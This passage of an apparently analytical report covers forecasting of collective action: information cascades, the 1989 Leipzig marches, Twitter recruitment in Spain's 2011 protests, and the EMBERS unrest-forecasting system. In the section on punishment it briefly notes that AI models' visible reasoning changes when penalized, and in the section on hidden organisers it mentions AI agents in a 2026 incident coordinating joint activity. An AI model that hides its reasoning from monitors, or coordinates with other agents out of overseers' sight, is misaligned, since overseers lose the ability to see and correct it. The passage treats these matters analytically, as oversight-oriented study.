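If the first two agree, a cascade starts and everyone after them makes the same choice. If they disagree, the process restarts with the next two, so the village has a 59.5 ÷ (59.5 + 19.5), or about 75%, chance of settling on the right choice and about a 25% chance of settling on the wrong one. It also settles quickly, because the chance that no cascade has started after ten villagers is 0.21 to the fifth power, or about 0.04%.

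A villager who ignored everybody else would be right 70% of the time, so watching the others gains her only five percentage points. If the villagers could see each other's hints, a village of 100 would almost certainly get the answer right, but the cascade keeps them from pooling what they know.

This also makes cascades fragile. If 1,000 villagers have planted the corn, the last 998 add no evidence, because they would have planted it whatever their hints were. A newcomer who understands this sees a 75% chance that the corn is better. An unfavourable hint of her own lowers that to about 57%, so she still plants it. Suppose an agricultural office then publishes an unfavourable report of a kind that is right only 60% of the time, making it weaker evidence than one villager's hint. The report and an unfavourable hint together lower her estimate to about 47%, so she doesn't plant it. Her choice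 depends on her own hint again, so later villagers can learn from it, and the cascade may reverse.

Public information can therefore correct many mistakes. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that if hints are right 75% of the time and there is no public information, the 1,000th person is in a correct cascade 81% of the time. An average of one public release per 1,000 people raises this to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%. They cite a New Mexico village with 84 corn growers as a possible real case. The share planting a new hybrid rose from nothing in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% two years later. The hybrid yielded three times as much as the old corn, but the villagers had decided that it tasted worse.

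Conformity that rests on punishment is usually sturdier than an information cascade. Each additional person who conforms makes it harder for others to deviate, and a small shock matters only if people happen to be close to a tipping point. A later survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues explains that information cascades tend to bring people close to such a point.

### Telling the explanations apart

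Evidence about private opinion could help distinguish the explanations. If preference falsification explains Leipzig, anonymous polls should have found widespread discontent before the first march. If people learned from the marches, opinions should also have shifted after each surprising turnout, even among those who stayed at home. In an information cascade, people whose own experience of the government was good would have marched just because others had, and a little contrary news could have made them stop.

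An information cascade is the least convincing explanation of the marches. The basic model leaves out punishment, and people who feared violence had a strong reason to think for themselves before following a crowd. The movement also survived police violence, arrests and threats of worse. The model may better describe some of the quiet years before the marches, if people who saw their neighbours conforming concluded that the government could not be so bad.

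Choosing between Kuran and Lohmann is harder. The protests' rapid growth and the general surprise fit both accounts, and each may be right about different people. A woman who had hated the government for years might have marched because the crowd made it safer, while her neighbour might have changed his mind about the government because she marched.

The sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp and two colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 1,300 Leipzig residents in late 1990, and many said they had believed their own participation would make a difference. Opp argued that people overestimate their influence and that this helps explain why they protest. Lohmann objected that the respondents already knew the protests had succeeded, and called the potential for hindsight bias "mind-boggling". Opp replied that the surveys were better evidence of what protesters thought than a formal model with unrealistic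 assumptions and no data.

The model is still useful for thinking about warnings. In it, ten people can overthrow a government if at least three of them revolt. Each would lose something by taking part, in a random amount known only to her, and joins only if the chance that she will decide the outcome is worth that loss. The group can settle into any of three patterns, in which each person takes part with a probability of 0%, about 3.6% or about 28%. The revolt's chance of success is zero, about 0.5% or about 57%, respectively. The people's grievances are the same in all three cases and only their expectations of each other differ, so someone who had measured the grievances perfectly would still not know whether to expect a revolt. Lohmann concedes that such models are harder to reconcile with crowds of many thousands, where one person is very unlikely to decide the outcome.

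Emigration raises a more basic doubt about all of these explanations. Tens of thousands of East Germans left through neighbouring countries in the summer of 1989, and the Museum in der Runden Ecke credits the exodus with prompting more people to protest openly at home. Almost everyone knew about the exodus, so it could have been a common cause that raised turnout for a while even if nobody had paid attention to the previous march. Emigration also removed people who might have marched, but those who left gave up a lot and did so publicly, so others could learn about the discontent from their leaving. Because we can't observe Leipzig without the emigration, we can't measure how much of the growth came from the marches themselves.

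The churches' main contribution may have been a place and a time. Chronik der Wende's *The Fall of the Wall* points out that people could express discontent in the relative safety of church buildings when they could not elsewhere. The weekly prayers also created what game theorists call a *focal point*, an obvious choice for people who want to meet but cannot make arrangements. Anyone in Leipzig who wanted to protest knew where to go on a Monday without anyone having to issue a call.

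Deutschlandmuseum credits civil rights activists with restarting the Monday demonstrations in September. But no group organised the gathering of 9 October, according to Opp, Voss and Gern's *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution* (1995). Gareth Dale, who has written on the East German protests, reports the book's finding that opposition groups had very little success in getting others to protest. Dale had the impression that members of these groups were considerably more likely than others to attend, but he accepts the research. He also quotes an organiser of New Forum, an opposition group, who remembered that many people signed up but very few would do any political work.

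The Leipzig marches were therefore leaderless in the sense that matters to an observer. Activists helped start them and churches provided a meeting place, but nobody directed their growth from 5,000 people to 70,000. If most of the marchers had come from dissident groups, onlookers could have dismissed them more easily as the government's usual opponents.

### What punishment hides from an observer

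Very few people protested in Leipzig in the summer of 1989, though hundreds of thousands would soon march there. An accurate count of protesters that summer would have measured how many people were willing to be seen protesting, but an observer needed to know how many were discontented. Harsher punishment would have lowered the count and made it an even worse guide to discontent. The same problem arises with AI models whose visible reasoning changes when it is penalized.

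An observer can partly get around this by making it safe to answer, as the Leipzig youth researchers tried to do. But people also have to believe that it is safe, which is hard in a state with a secret police force.

Changes in turnout were more informative than its level. The 5,000 or so marchers of 25 September were a small crowd by later standards, but they came out a week after police had arrested people for doing the same thing. The crowd of 6 November was the largest, but someone who had seen 250,000 people march two weeks earlier would have learned little from it. An observer also needs a record of what people expected in order to recognise a surprise, and nobody seems to have kept one. The previous week's turnout is a crude substitute, especially if the danger of marching has changed since.

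Observers could also learn from who joined the crowd. On 25 September, people who had been waiting in the side streets joined the churchgoers. Dale's *Who were 'the people'?* quotes one marcher who remembered walking into the crowd "completely alone" and shouting "We are the people!" When people who belong to no group begin to turn up, membership lists and surveillance of known activists become a poor guide to how many will come next time.

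Even an observer who read these signs correctly would have had little time. The first march on the ring road came two weeks before the march of 70,000 and just over six weeks before the Wall fell. Nobody can tell from Leipzig how often such signs mislead, because researchers chose to study it after the protests had succeeded, and surprising marches that led to nothing attract less attention. The Leipzig authorities raised an alarm before 9 October, but they expected a riot.

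## Spain's 2011 protests and coordination through personal networks

Protesters in Leipzig could gather at a church on a fixed day of the week. In Spain, the date for a protest, Sunday 15 May 2011, spread online while the news media ignored it. Tens of thousands marched in 59 cities that day against the handling of the financial crisis and the dominance of two political parties. Hundreds then stayed to camp in city squares.

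*The Dynamics of Protest Recruitment through an Online Network* (Gonzalez-Bailon, Borge-Holthoefer and colleagues, 2011) gives a timeline of the following week. Police tried to evict the campers on 17 May, and protesters set up camps in several more cities. On 18 May, four days before local and regional elections, the authorities declared the protests illegal, but thousands of people gathered in the squares anyway. By 21 May the crowds had grown to tens of thousands. The campers ran their sites through committees and open assemblies until they left in early June. Spaniards called the movement 15-M, after its start on 15 May, or the *Indignados*, the indignant ones.

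Established parties and unions played little part in starting the protests, largely because the protesters saw them as part of the problem. The governing Socialists had responded to the crisis with spending cuts, and the protesters thought the conservative opposition was no better. "Don't vote for them" was the third most common tag on their messages. The two largest union federations had agreed with the government in February 2011 to raise the pension age.

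The first march was called by an online platform named Democracia Real Ya ("Real Democracy Now"). The platform had formed about three months earlier, and hundreds of groups joined it, from small local associations to branches of international campaigns. The march therefore had organisers, and only the growth that followed needs to be explained without them. Even an observer who knew about the call would have had little reason to single it out, because demonstrations were common in Spain. According to *Political Protest in Times of Crisis*, there were 10,000 in 2007, 15,000 in 2008 and more than 40,000 in 2013.

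### Connective action

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups often fail to act even when all their members would benefit. Suppose a successful protest would be worth €10,000 to a worker, and her presence raises its chance of success by one in a million. Her expected gain from going is one cent, less than the bus fare, and if the protest succeeds she will benefit even if she stayed home. If everyone reasons this way, nobody goes. Olson's solution to this *free-rider problem* was an organisation that could compel people to contribute or give its members something extra, as a union does when it offers legal help.

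The political scientists Lance Bennett and Alexandra Segerberg described another solution in *The Logic of Connective Action* (2012) and used the Indignados as a leading example. They use *collective action* for the kind Olson had in mind, where organisations gather resources and persuade people to adopt a common identity. *Connective action* is large-scale action organised through personal sharing on digital networks, with little or no role for formal organisations.

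The difference is what people get from taking part. Olson's worker gives something up now for a benefit that depends on winning. Someone who posts a photograph of herself with a handwritten sign is also telling her friends about her life, which she may enjoy whether or not the protest succeeds. She also does some of an organiser's work, because her friends learn that the protest exists and that she supports it, and they can adapt her post and pass it on. Nobody needs a membership list, because each participant brings her own contacts. Bennett and Segerberg therefore treat the communication network as a form of organisation.

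This works best with slogans that people can easily make their own. "We are the 99 percent", from the Occupy protests that began in New York in September 2011, invited people to add their own stories of debt or illness. In Spain, a person angry about evictions and another angry about corruption could both post "they don't represent us" without agreeing on a programme. Bennett and Segerberg distinguish three types of network:

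| Type of network | What organisations do | What participants share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisationally brokered (collective action) | Form a coalition, agree on demands and manage participation | The coalition's demands and identity | A traditional union march |
| Organisationally enabled (connective action) | Provide tools and a broad theme but stay in the background | Their own versions of the theme | Put People First, a 2009 campaign by British charities and unions |
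| Self-organising (connective action) | Little or nothing | Personal stories, pictures and slogans | The Indignados and Occupy |

These are ideal types. The 15 May march, which hundreds of groups supported, arguably belongs in the middle row, and the camps in the bottom row.

The theory explains easy acts, such as posting a slogan, better than demanding ones. Sleeping in a square that the police may clear is a real sacrifice, so the free-rider problem returns. The campers may have needed the safety of numbers, as Granovetter's rioters did. There is also some doubt about how much organising happened on Twitter (now X). *Counter-Discourse Activism on Social Media* describes work on protests in Spain, Greece and the United States in which Theocharis and colleagues found that tweets at the height of the protests mostly spread information about the movement and seldom called for action.

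### A threshold for every user

Gonzalez-Bailon and colleagues used Twitter data to look for thresholds in a real protest. They collected 581,750 Spanish-language messages that users in Spain posted from 25 April to 25 May. Each message contained at least one of 70 protest-related *hashtags*, words marked with # that let anyone find posts on a subject. The researchers estimated that they had captured more than a third of all tweets about the protests. They also recorded who followed whom among 87,569 users, a network of about six million links.

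They counted a user as recruited from her first protest message onwards. Her threshold was the share of the accounts she followed that were already active at that moment:

threshold = *k*ₐ / *k*ᵢₙ

Here *k*ᵢₙ is the number of accounts she followed, and *k*ₐ is the number of those that had already posted about the protests. If she followed 40 accounts and 10 of them had posted, her threshold was 0.25.

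Only about 10% of the users had posted by the first march, but 98% had ten days later. Their thresholds were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, apart from peaks at 0 and 0.5. The researchers interpreted the peak at 0 as people who started on their own, and the one at 0.5 as people who joined once half of their contacts had. Users who posted before the march had lower thresholds on average.

The 98% is a share of the researchers' sample, which they built from people who had posted about the protests, not of the Spanish public or even of Spanish Twitter users. The sample therefore contains almost nobody who watched and never joined, and a threshold model can't predict where a protest will stop without data on those people.

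The even spread of thresholds is also ambiguous, because it would appear if users had joined in random order and ignored one another. Someone who joined after 30% of the others would have found about 30% of her contacts already active, and likewise for any other percentage, so the measured thresholds would run evenly from 0 to 1 although nobody had a threshold. Part of the peak at 0.5 may also come from users who follow few accounts, since someone who follows two can only have a measured threshold of 0, 0.5 or 1.

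A second version of the network kept only links between users who followed each other, which left out some 7,000 *broadcasters*, widely followed users who did not follow their followers back. In this version, about ten times as many early participants had a threshold of 0. Many people who seemed to have started on their own had been following a broadcaster who had already posted. An observer who can see only some of the channels will therefore overestimate how many people acted spontaneously.

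### Bursts of recruitment

In Granovetter's model, it doesn't matter whether the others joined last month or in the past hour. Gonzalez-Bailon and colleagues tested whether this timing mattered in Spain. They measured how fast each user's number of active contacts was growing by dividing the number who had just joined by the new total. A rise from six active contacts to eight in one step scored 2/8, or 0.25, and a rise from two to eight scored 0.75.

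Users with thresholds of 0.2 or above tended to join just after a sudden increase in the number of their contacts joining, and the pattern was stronger at higher thresholds. Users with thresholds below 0.2 joined without such an increase. The researchers concluded that several contacts joining within a short time put more pressure on a person than the same number joining over weeks. Users with thresholds between 0.2 and 0.5 seem to have been pivotal, because most of the late joiners joined only after them.

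But a burst may also have a common cause. When police moved against the camps on 17 May, a user and her friends might all have posted within the hour, even if she had read none of their posts. The researchers acknowledge that they could not control for news from outside Twitter or for existing similarities between friends, so they may have overestimated influence.

Because the news media arrived late, the researchers could partly check whether television had recruited people directly. They reasoned that if it had, more users would have joined after 15 May while few of their contacts were active. They found no significant shift of that kind. The check is weaker than it seems, because if television had prompted everybody and some had reacted more slowly, the slow ones would still have found most of their contacts posting.

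Posting about a protest is also different from attending it. *Social Networks and Protest Participation* (Larson et al., 2016) uses records of both attendance and Twitter ties from the 2015 Charlie Hebdo protests in Paris. People who attended were more closely connected to one another than comparable users were. This is consistent with people drawing each other in, though friends with the same opinions might also attend the same protest without any persuasion.

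### Starters and spreaders

Gonzalez-Bailon and colleagues then asked where in the network the early participants were, and whether the same people spread messages furthest. To locate users, they used *k-core decomposition*, which repeatedly removes everyone with only one connection until no such users are left, then does the same for two connections, three, and so on. The last users remaining form the core, which had 1,308 users in the full network. Core users do not always have the most connections, but they are connected to well-connected people.

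Early participants were scattered across the network, but the users who started large chains of messages tended to be in its core. The researchers treated two messages as part of one chain if a user posted and one of her followers posted soon afterwards. Nearly all chains ended quickly. One of the rare large ones reached about 35,000 people, including those who saw a message but sent none.

The finding about spreaders needs some caution because the researchers had no data on who had forwarded whose message. Two people who reacted separately to the same eviction would be counted as a chain if one followed the other. Such coincidences are more likely for users with many connections, which could make the core look more influential than it was.

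If the finding about starters is right, an observer who watched only the best-connected accounts would have missed most of the people who started recruitment. The researchers suggest that Democracia Real Ya's loose structure helped recruitment, because a coalition of many small groups places early participants in many parts of the network.

### People at the edge

In *The Critical Periphery in the Growth of Social Protests*, Barberá, Wang and colleagues (2015) tried to measure what people who only forward protest messages contribute. Critics often dismiss such people as "slacktivists". The paper's largest dataset contains about 30 million tweets by 2.9 million users and covers the 2013 protests that began as a sit-in to protect Gezi Park in Istanbul. A large Turkish news channel showed a documentary about penguins during the protests, so many people depended on social media for news.

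The researchers used the same k-core method to divide users into layers, this time according to who had *retweeted*, or forwarded, whose messages. The outermost layer held 38% of users, the next layer held 15%, and the innermost held 0.13%. Users who had tweeted from the area of the park were concentrated in the core, and most forwarded messages originated there.

To see how much the edge mattered, Barberá and colleagues simulated removing layers, starting from the outside. They measured *reach* by adding up the followers of everyone who remained. Without the outer five layers, reach fell by slightly more than half, while the number of messages fell less. Reach fell by a similar amount when they removed the outer three layers of two smaller networks, which had formed around Occupy and the Indignados in May 2012.

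Removing the outer two layers was bound to cut the reach by about half, because they contained 53% of the users and users in every layer had similar numbers of followers on average. The measure of reach counts a person twice if she follows two participants, and it doesn't record whether she read anything or went to the park.

Removing the outer layers of the protest networks reduced reach more than activity, unlike in two other Twitter conversations. In 7.5 million tweets about the 2014 Oscars, it reduced activity more than reach, and in a year of tweets about the American minimum wage, it reduced both by similar amounts. The protest networks therefore had an unusual division of labour, in which a small core wrote a large share of the messages and a large periphery extended their audience.

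Steinert-Threlkeld (2017), in *Spontaneous Collective Action*, studied protests themselves rather than online reach. The study combined daily protest counts from 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa, over 14 months in 2010 and 2011, with tweets whose location was known, and measured how many connections each person had. The activity of well-connected people had no effect on the level of protest, while the activity of people with few connections accounted for its changes. There was also some evidence that mobilisation efforts by well-connected people led to fewer protests.

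One reason may be that onlookers discount known activists, as in Lohmann's account of Leipzig. But the causation could also run the other way, if prominent activists make more effort when a movement is flagging.

"Periphery" means different things in the two studies. Barberá's peripheral users rarely forwarded messages or had their own forwarded, but they had about as many followers as other users. Steinert-Threlkeld's peripheral users had few connections. The studies therefore support each other less directly than they appear to from their use of the same word.

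### Hidden organisers

The sociologist Paolo Gerbaudo doubts that any of these movements was leaderless. For *Tweets and the Streets* (2012), he interviewed activists in Egypt, Spain and the United States. He argues that the people who ran popular pages and accounts acted as choreographers, choosing the symbols, building up excitement, and suggesting when and where to gather, while denying that they led anyone. On this view, Democracia Real Ya provided leadership in Spain but preferred not to call it that.

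Interviews can uncover work that leaves no trace in a follower network. They are less reliable for judging how much that work mattered, since people who helped plan a successful protest may overestimate their own importance. In Spain, Gerbaudo's argument is strongest for the march of 15 May, which had a date, a slogan and a platform behind it. It is weaker for the spread of the camps, because hundreds of people decided to stay after the march, and camps appeared in other cities within a day of the police action of 17 May.

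Large studies of online data do not settle the dispute in favour of spontaneity either. *Broadcasters and Hidden Influentials in Online Protest Diffusion* (2012), by three of the researchers who studied recruitment in Spain, still treated it as an open question whether online networks decentralise the spread of information. Leadership can also change over time. In tweets about a student uprising in Mexico and protests over bus fares in Brazil, *Shifting Stakes* (Spiro and Monroy-Hernández, 2016) found that individuals were prominent at first and organisations took over as the movements dwindled. Some of the AI agents in an incident of July 2026 likewise became coordinators only after the joint activity had begun.

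The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci accepts that digital networks let people gather without much leadership, but considers this a weakness. In *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017), she points out that organisers spent months arranging the 1963 March on Washington, and that such work builds the ability to make decisions together. A movement that grows large in days can skip that stage. It may then suffer what she calls a *tactical freeze*, repeating its first tactic because nobody has the authority to negotiate or change course.

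The Indignados partly fit this description. Their assemblies could run a camp, but the movement also implicitly aimed to move votes from the two main parties to smaller ones in the elections of 22 May, and the conservative Popular Party won overwhelmingly. A week of protest was perhaps unlikely to change that result. The movement had a longer-term effect through Podemos, a party founded in 2014 that drew on the movement's activists and ideas.

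If Tufekci is right, the start of such a movement may be hard to foresee, but its next moves may be fairly easy to predict because it will probably repeat what it has just done. She also argues that a big march is now weaker evidence of a movement's strength than it was in 1963, because a crowd of the same size took far more organisation then. An observer who compares turnout across decades could therefore overestimate the later movement.

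### What an observer could have watched

An observer with access to the follower network could have counted, hour by hour, how many users had just seen several of their contacts begin to post. In Spain, most users who joined did so after such a *burst of exposure*. These bursts would have been more useful for judging how far the protest would spread than for predicting its start, because nearly nine in ten users first posted after the march.

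Growing activity at the periphery is another possible sign. *Signs of criticality in social explosions* cites work by Borge-Holthoefer and colleagues showing that poorly connected users overshadow the most central ones during periods of explosive activity. An observer would have to compare the periphery with its own level a few days earlier, because a large periphery alone is little evidence of success. The international protests of May 2012 mobilised fewer people than those of the previous year, yet Barberá and colleagues found much the same structure in them as in the huge Gezi protests.

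The best-tested sign is *convergence on shared tags*. *Online social networks and offline protest* (Steinert-Threlkeld, Mocanu and colleagues, 2015) used almost 14 million tweets from the same 16 Arab Spring countries. It took all the hashtags used in a country on a given day, whether or not they were about protest, and measured how unequally people used them with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. The coefficient is 0 if all tags are equally common and approaches 1 as use concentrates on one tag. For example, if people use one tag 910 times and nine others ten times each, it is 0.81. The highest value in the study was 0.85, in Egypt on 2 February 2011, when supporters of President Hosni Mubarak attacked protesters in Cairo's Tahrir Square.

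More convergence on one day was associated with more protests the next day. This held after the researchers controlled for lasting differences between countries, events that affected the whole region on a particular day, and the previous level of protest. It also held when they excluded the days with the most protest, or all tweets in English. The share of tweets with a hashtag predicted protests less well. Tweets by known activists or the most active users did not explain the result, although tweets by media organisations had some effect of their own.

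The researchers suggest that a dominant tag lets people see that others are interested and that others can see this too, much like the public notice that creates common knowledge. They caution that the relationship may not hold in democracies, where protest is less dangerous and people have less need to be sure that others will join them. The sign might therefore have been weaker in Spain.

Convergence can also produce false alarms. The day of greatest convergence in Qatar was 2 December 2010, when the country won the right to host the World Cup. An observer has to check what the tag is about, which is easy with a football tournament and harder with a new slogan. The lead time is also short, since the study tested for protests only one day ahead. In Bahrain, convergence rose sharply almost immediately after the protests started, too late to warn of the first one.

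## EMBERS and the record of forecasting unrest

The studies of Spain and the Arab Spring used data about protests that had already happened, whereas EMBERS, an automated system, had to forecast civil unrest in ten Latin American countries before it happened. From November 2012 it emailed its forecasts around the clock to its sponsor, the American intelligence research agency IARPA. A separate organisation, MITRE, compared the forecasts with what happened.

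*'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014) reports that the system sent more than 12,000 warnings in its first 15 months. Each warning gave the date, city and reason for a predicted protest, the group that would take part, and a probability. *EMBERS at 4 years* (Muthiah, Butler and colleagues, 2016) reproduces one warning, which predicted that business people in Caracas would protest violently over economic policy on 18 February 2014.

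### Five models and one list of alerts

EMBERS collected tweets, news articles, blogs and Facebook event pages. It also used exchange rates, food prices, databases of political events, and the number of people using Tor, software that hides a user's identity and location. Five models made separate predictions from this material.

| Model | Main data | What it looked for |
|---|---|---|
| Planned protest | News, blogs, tweets, Facebook | Announcements of a protest on a future date |
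| Volume | Tweets, news, economic and event data | Daily counts that had gone with protests in the past |
| Dynamic query expansion | Tweets | New words appearing alongside words such as "protest" |
| Cascades | Tweets | Chains of protest-related messages between connected users |
| Baseline | MITRE's record of past protests | Combinations of place, group, type of protest and weekday that had recurred in the past three months |

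Dynamic query expansion helped detect protests over causes nobody had thought to list, such as a shortage of toilet paper in Venezuela in 2014.

The system then merged the predictions. If two alerts differed only in their dates, and by no more than two days, it treated them as one. It filled in missing details with whatever was most common in past events, and could replace an unlikely city with a more likely one nearby. It then estimated how accurate each alert would be and dropped those with the lowest estimates. With a stricter cut-off, the remaining alerts were more accurate, but the system missed more protests. Some government analysts wanted a long list to sift by hand, while others wanted fewer, more reliable alerts.

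### What the scores measured

MITRE's analysts read newspapers and recorded each protest they found in the same format as the alerts. Under the basic rules, an alert could match a protest if both were in the same country, the predicted date was within seven days of the real one, and EMBERS had sent the alert before the day a newspaper reported the protest. A program then chose the set of matches with the highest total quality.

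Quality scores ran from 0 to 4, with up to one point each for the date, place, type of protest and group. The date score fell by one seventh for each day of error, so an alert that was two days off but otherwise perfect scored 3.71.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues report a precision of 69%, a recall of 82%, an average quality of 3.11 and an average lead time of 8.88 days. The lead time overstates how far ahead of the protests the alerts came, because it ends when a newspaper reports the protest. If people march on Monday and the newspaper reports it on Wednesday, an alert sent on Tuesday counts as a day early.

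The matching rules were also generous enough that random alerts could score well. Suppose a country has 100 protests spread over a month, and a system sends 80 alerts for it on random dates. Nearly all of them will match a protest within seven days, so precision will be close to 100% and recall close to 80%.

It is therefore more informative to compare EMBERS with a simple forecast the researchers built, which used only the rate of protests over the previous three months. EMBERS's quality score was higher by about 0.4 points under the basic rules, and by about 1.0 when the predicted and actual places also had to be within 300 kilometres of each other. This means EMBERS did add information about where protests would happen.

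The four-year review by Muthiah and colleagues gives results for three stages of the project.

| Measure | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 36 | Target for month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 59% | 94% | 87% | 80% |
| Recall | 80% | 65% | 79% | 80% |
| Average lead time | 3.89 days | 7.54 days | 9.76 days | 7 days |
| Average quality | 2.57 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.5 |

Precision rose sharply in the second year while recall fell, the usual trade-off. Lead time was the easiest target to meet because organisers sometimes announce protests weeks ahead.

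### Finding calls to protest

In *Planned Protest Modeling in News and Social Media*, Muthiah, Huang and colleagues checked the background of 288 protests. They found advance announcements for 225 (78%), classed 49 as spontaneous, and could not classify the other 14. Organisers who want a large crowd have to tell strangers where and when to come, so anyone who reads the announcement can forecast the protest.

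Their model searched for phrases that combined a word such as "protest" or "strike" with one such as "plan" or "announce", and for a future date in the same sentence. It used the publication date to interpret vague dates, so "Friday" in a tweet of 10 June 2014 became 13 June. It then had to work out the place, which was difficult because "Los Angeles" might mean the city in California or a place in Chile or Argentina, and a news article often mentions several towns.

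In March 2014, the model achieved a precision of 73% and a recall of 51%, with an average lead time of about four days. Over the whole evaluation, its predictions were off by an average of 1.2 days and 45 kilometres. News and blogs gave earlier warning than Twitter or Facebook and caught more protests. Results depended heavily on how much people published online. Recall was 69% in Venezuela but only 3% in El Salvador.

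This is useful, but predicting unplanned action is a different task. Here, people have already announced their decision to protest, and the model only has to find and interpret the announcement.

### Inferring unplanned action from cascades

Cadena, Korkmaz and colleagues (2015), in *Forecasting Social Unrest Using Activity Cascades*, tried to forecast protests from the pattern of messages instead. They defined message chains as the study of Spain's protests did. They kept only tweets with at least three protest-related keywords, and built a second set of chains from mentions and retweets. Each day they measured the number, size, duration and growth of the chains, and used these measurements to estimate the chance of a protest somewhere in the country one or two days later.

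They also proved a condition under which chains stay small compared with the network:

α × Δ × ρ < 1

Here α is the posting rate of the most active user, Δ is the average time for which a post can still prompt another, and ρ measures how densely the network is connected. If every user had ten mutual followers, ρ would be 10, and if posts could prompt others for an average of four hours, chains would stay small as long as nobody posted more often than once every 40 hours. Above that rate, large chains become possible but not certain.

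In simulations on networks from ten real Mexican cascades, participation usually jumped abruptly as people posted more. But when the researchers removed users or tweets at random from real cascades, the cascades shrank gradually, so an observer can't count on a sharp threshold in practice.

The forecasts did better than keyword counts or a rule based on the previous day's events. In a 21-day test in November 2013, they were right on 20 days in Mexico and 76% of the time in Brazil and Venezuela. However, the test was short, and the forecasts did not specify the city or the reason. In the month for which Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared the models within EMBERS, the cascades model produced warnings for only Argentina and Venezuela.

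### June 2013 in Brazil

In June 2013, an increase in public transport fares from 3 to 3.20 reais set off Brazil's largest protests in two decades. Millions of people took part, and they were soon protesting corruption and police brutality too.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues presented this as a success, because EMBERS had forecast the rise and fall in the number of protests. According to the four-year review, which is more candid, EMBERS missed the start of the protests but then correctly forecast that they would multiply and spread to other cities. About 68% of its alerts in this period came from the planned-protest model, which means that much of its success came from reading announcements after the movement had begun. That model still did worse in Brazil than during Venezuela's 2014 protests, because many of the Brazilian protests were unplanned.

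Cadena and colleagues later tested the cascades model on the same month, training it only on earlier data. It raised an alarm on 26 of the 30 days and was right on 25 of them. There were protests on 29 days, so the model missed four of them, and its one false alarm fell on the only quiet day. Its overall accuracy was 83%, while predicting a protest every day would have been 97% accurate. The model's estimated probabilities did peak when the protests became nationwide and violent, which suggests that cascades may be better at tracking a movement's growth than at predicting its first day.

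Finding announcements therefore has the stronger record, though no test compared the two methods on equal terms. According to *From Seasonality to Semantics* (Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti, 2026), Weber and colleagues found a similar pattern on Twitter during the Arab Spring in Egypt. Messages that explicitly looked ahead to a protest helped to predict one, but there was no significant evidence that the general volume of political messages did.

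Neither method predicted the start of the protests in Brazil. The four-year review explains the difficulty by distinguishing a protest's cause from its timing. An observer may know that people are angry about transport and corruption without knowing which fare increase will set off protests, since most fare increases do not lead to a national uprising. Kuran had given a similar explanation of why revolutions surprise people.

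### Forecasting from a country's conditions

Another forecasting tradition uses slow-changing facts about a country, such as its wealth and type of government. Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), studied outbreaks of instability from 1955 to 2003. Their model used only a few variables. With a two-year lead time, it distinguished countries that became unstable from those that stayed stable with over 80% accuracy. It worked for both civil wars and reversals of democracy.

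Nonviolent uprisings have been harder to forecast. In *Can Structural Conditions Explain the Onset of Nonviolent Uprisings?*, Chenoweth and Ulfelder (2015) compared four explanations: people's grievances, social and economic modernisation, the resources available for organising, and openings in the political system. Political openings predicted uprisings best, including in cases they had held back for testing. But their forecasts for 2011 and 2012, which combined the strongest variables from all four explanations, had mixed results. They concluded that researchers should pay more attention to what people choose to do and less to background conditions.

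Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari (2022), in *When the Levee Breaks*, improved their forecasts by combining background conditions with short-term trends, but they still forecast armed conflict significantly better than unarmed uprisings. Oswald (2026), in *Listening to the Digital Pulse of Dissent*, explains that background conditions can help show which countries are at risk but are of limited use for predicting when unrest will occur. Models that rely on past violence tend to predict calm until violence has begun.

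Oswald looked for an earlier sign in edits to Wikipedia pages on 48 sensitive subjects, such as censorship and women's rights, in 93 autocracies. Combined with data on past protests, the edits often improved monthly forecasts. They helped predict rallies for the government as well as protests against it, so they seem to reflect political controversy in general.

### Recent tests with language models

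The most demanding recent test of unrest forecasting comes from Bolivia, where protesters often block major roads. Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti used language models to turn news headlines into numerical features, such as how strongly a headline suggested a roadblock. They combined these with weekly and yearly patterns to estimate the chance of a roadblock on any of six main routes. They tested the system on 1,762 days from August 2021 to June 2026, training it only on earlier data each time, and checked its forecasts against the road authority's records, not news reports.

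When forecasting one day ahead, the system gave a day with a roadblock a higher probability than a day without one 67.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened, was 0.220, compared with 0.247 for forecasts based only on seasonal patterns. Lower scores are better.

The improvement is modest. Roadblocks occurred on about 40% of days, so forecasting a 40% chance every day would have scored 0.24. The seasonal model did slightly worse than that, and the full system beat it by about 8%. The forecast covers the country as a whole because more than 90% of headlines did not name the road, so a lorry driver can't use it to decide which route to avoid.

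Language models asked directly for a forecast have sometimes done worse. In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) gave two older models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, the name of a country and a 30-day period, and asked whether deaths from armed conflict would rise more than 30% above their recent level. Llama predicted a rise in all 210 cases from countries that received little news coverage for their level of conflict. GPT-4o predicted no rise in each of the 120 cases from the most heavily covered countries, so it missed all five rises that occurred, including the one in Israel in October 2023.

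A simple statistical model that used recent deaths and trends, but not the country's identity, did better overall than either. Giving the language models recent event counts made their overall results worse. Their forecasts seemed to reflect a country's reputation for conflict instead of what had changed that month.

Those results do not describe the best current systems. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI models had matched superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on a test called ForecastBench. According to Epoch AI, some of its questions come from ACLED, a database of conflicts and protests. But the score also covers finance and other subjects, so it doesn't show how well a model can foresee an uprising. Dominus (2026) adds in *The Copier Line* that no forecaster clearly did better than copying the prediction-market prices supplied with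 some of the questions.

### Why rare events produce false alarms

In *New Approaches to Forecasting Civil Violence and Geopolitical Crises*, Soltani, Springman and Wibbels (2025) write that the start of a crisis is hard to forecast partly because it is rare.

Suppose an observer watches 1,000 populations, ten of which are about to act. A warning sign appears in 80% of the populations that are about to act and in 5% of those that are not. The sign produces eight true alarms and about 50 false ones (5% of 990), so its precision, the share of alarms that are right, is about 14%. To make half the alarms right without losing any true ones, the observer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.8%.

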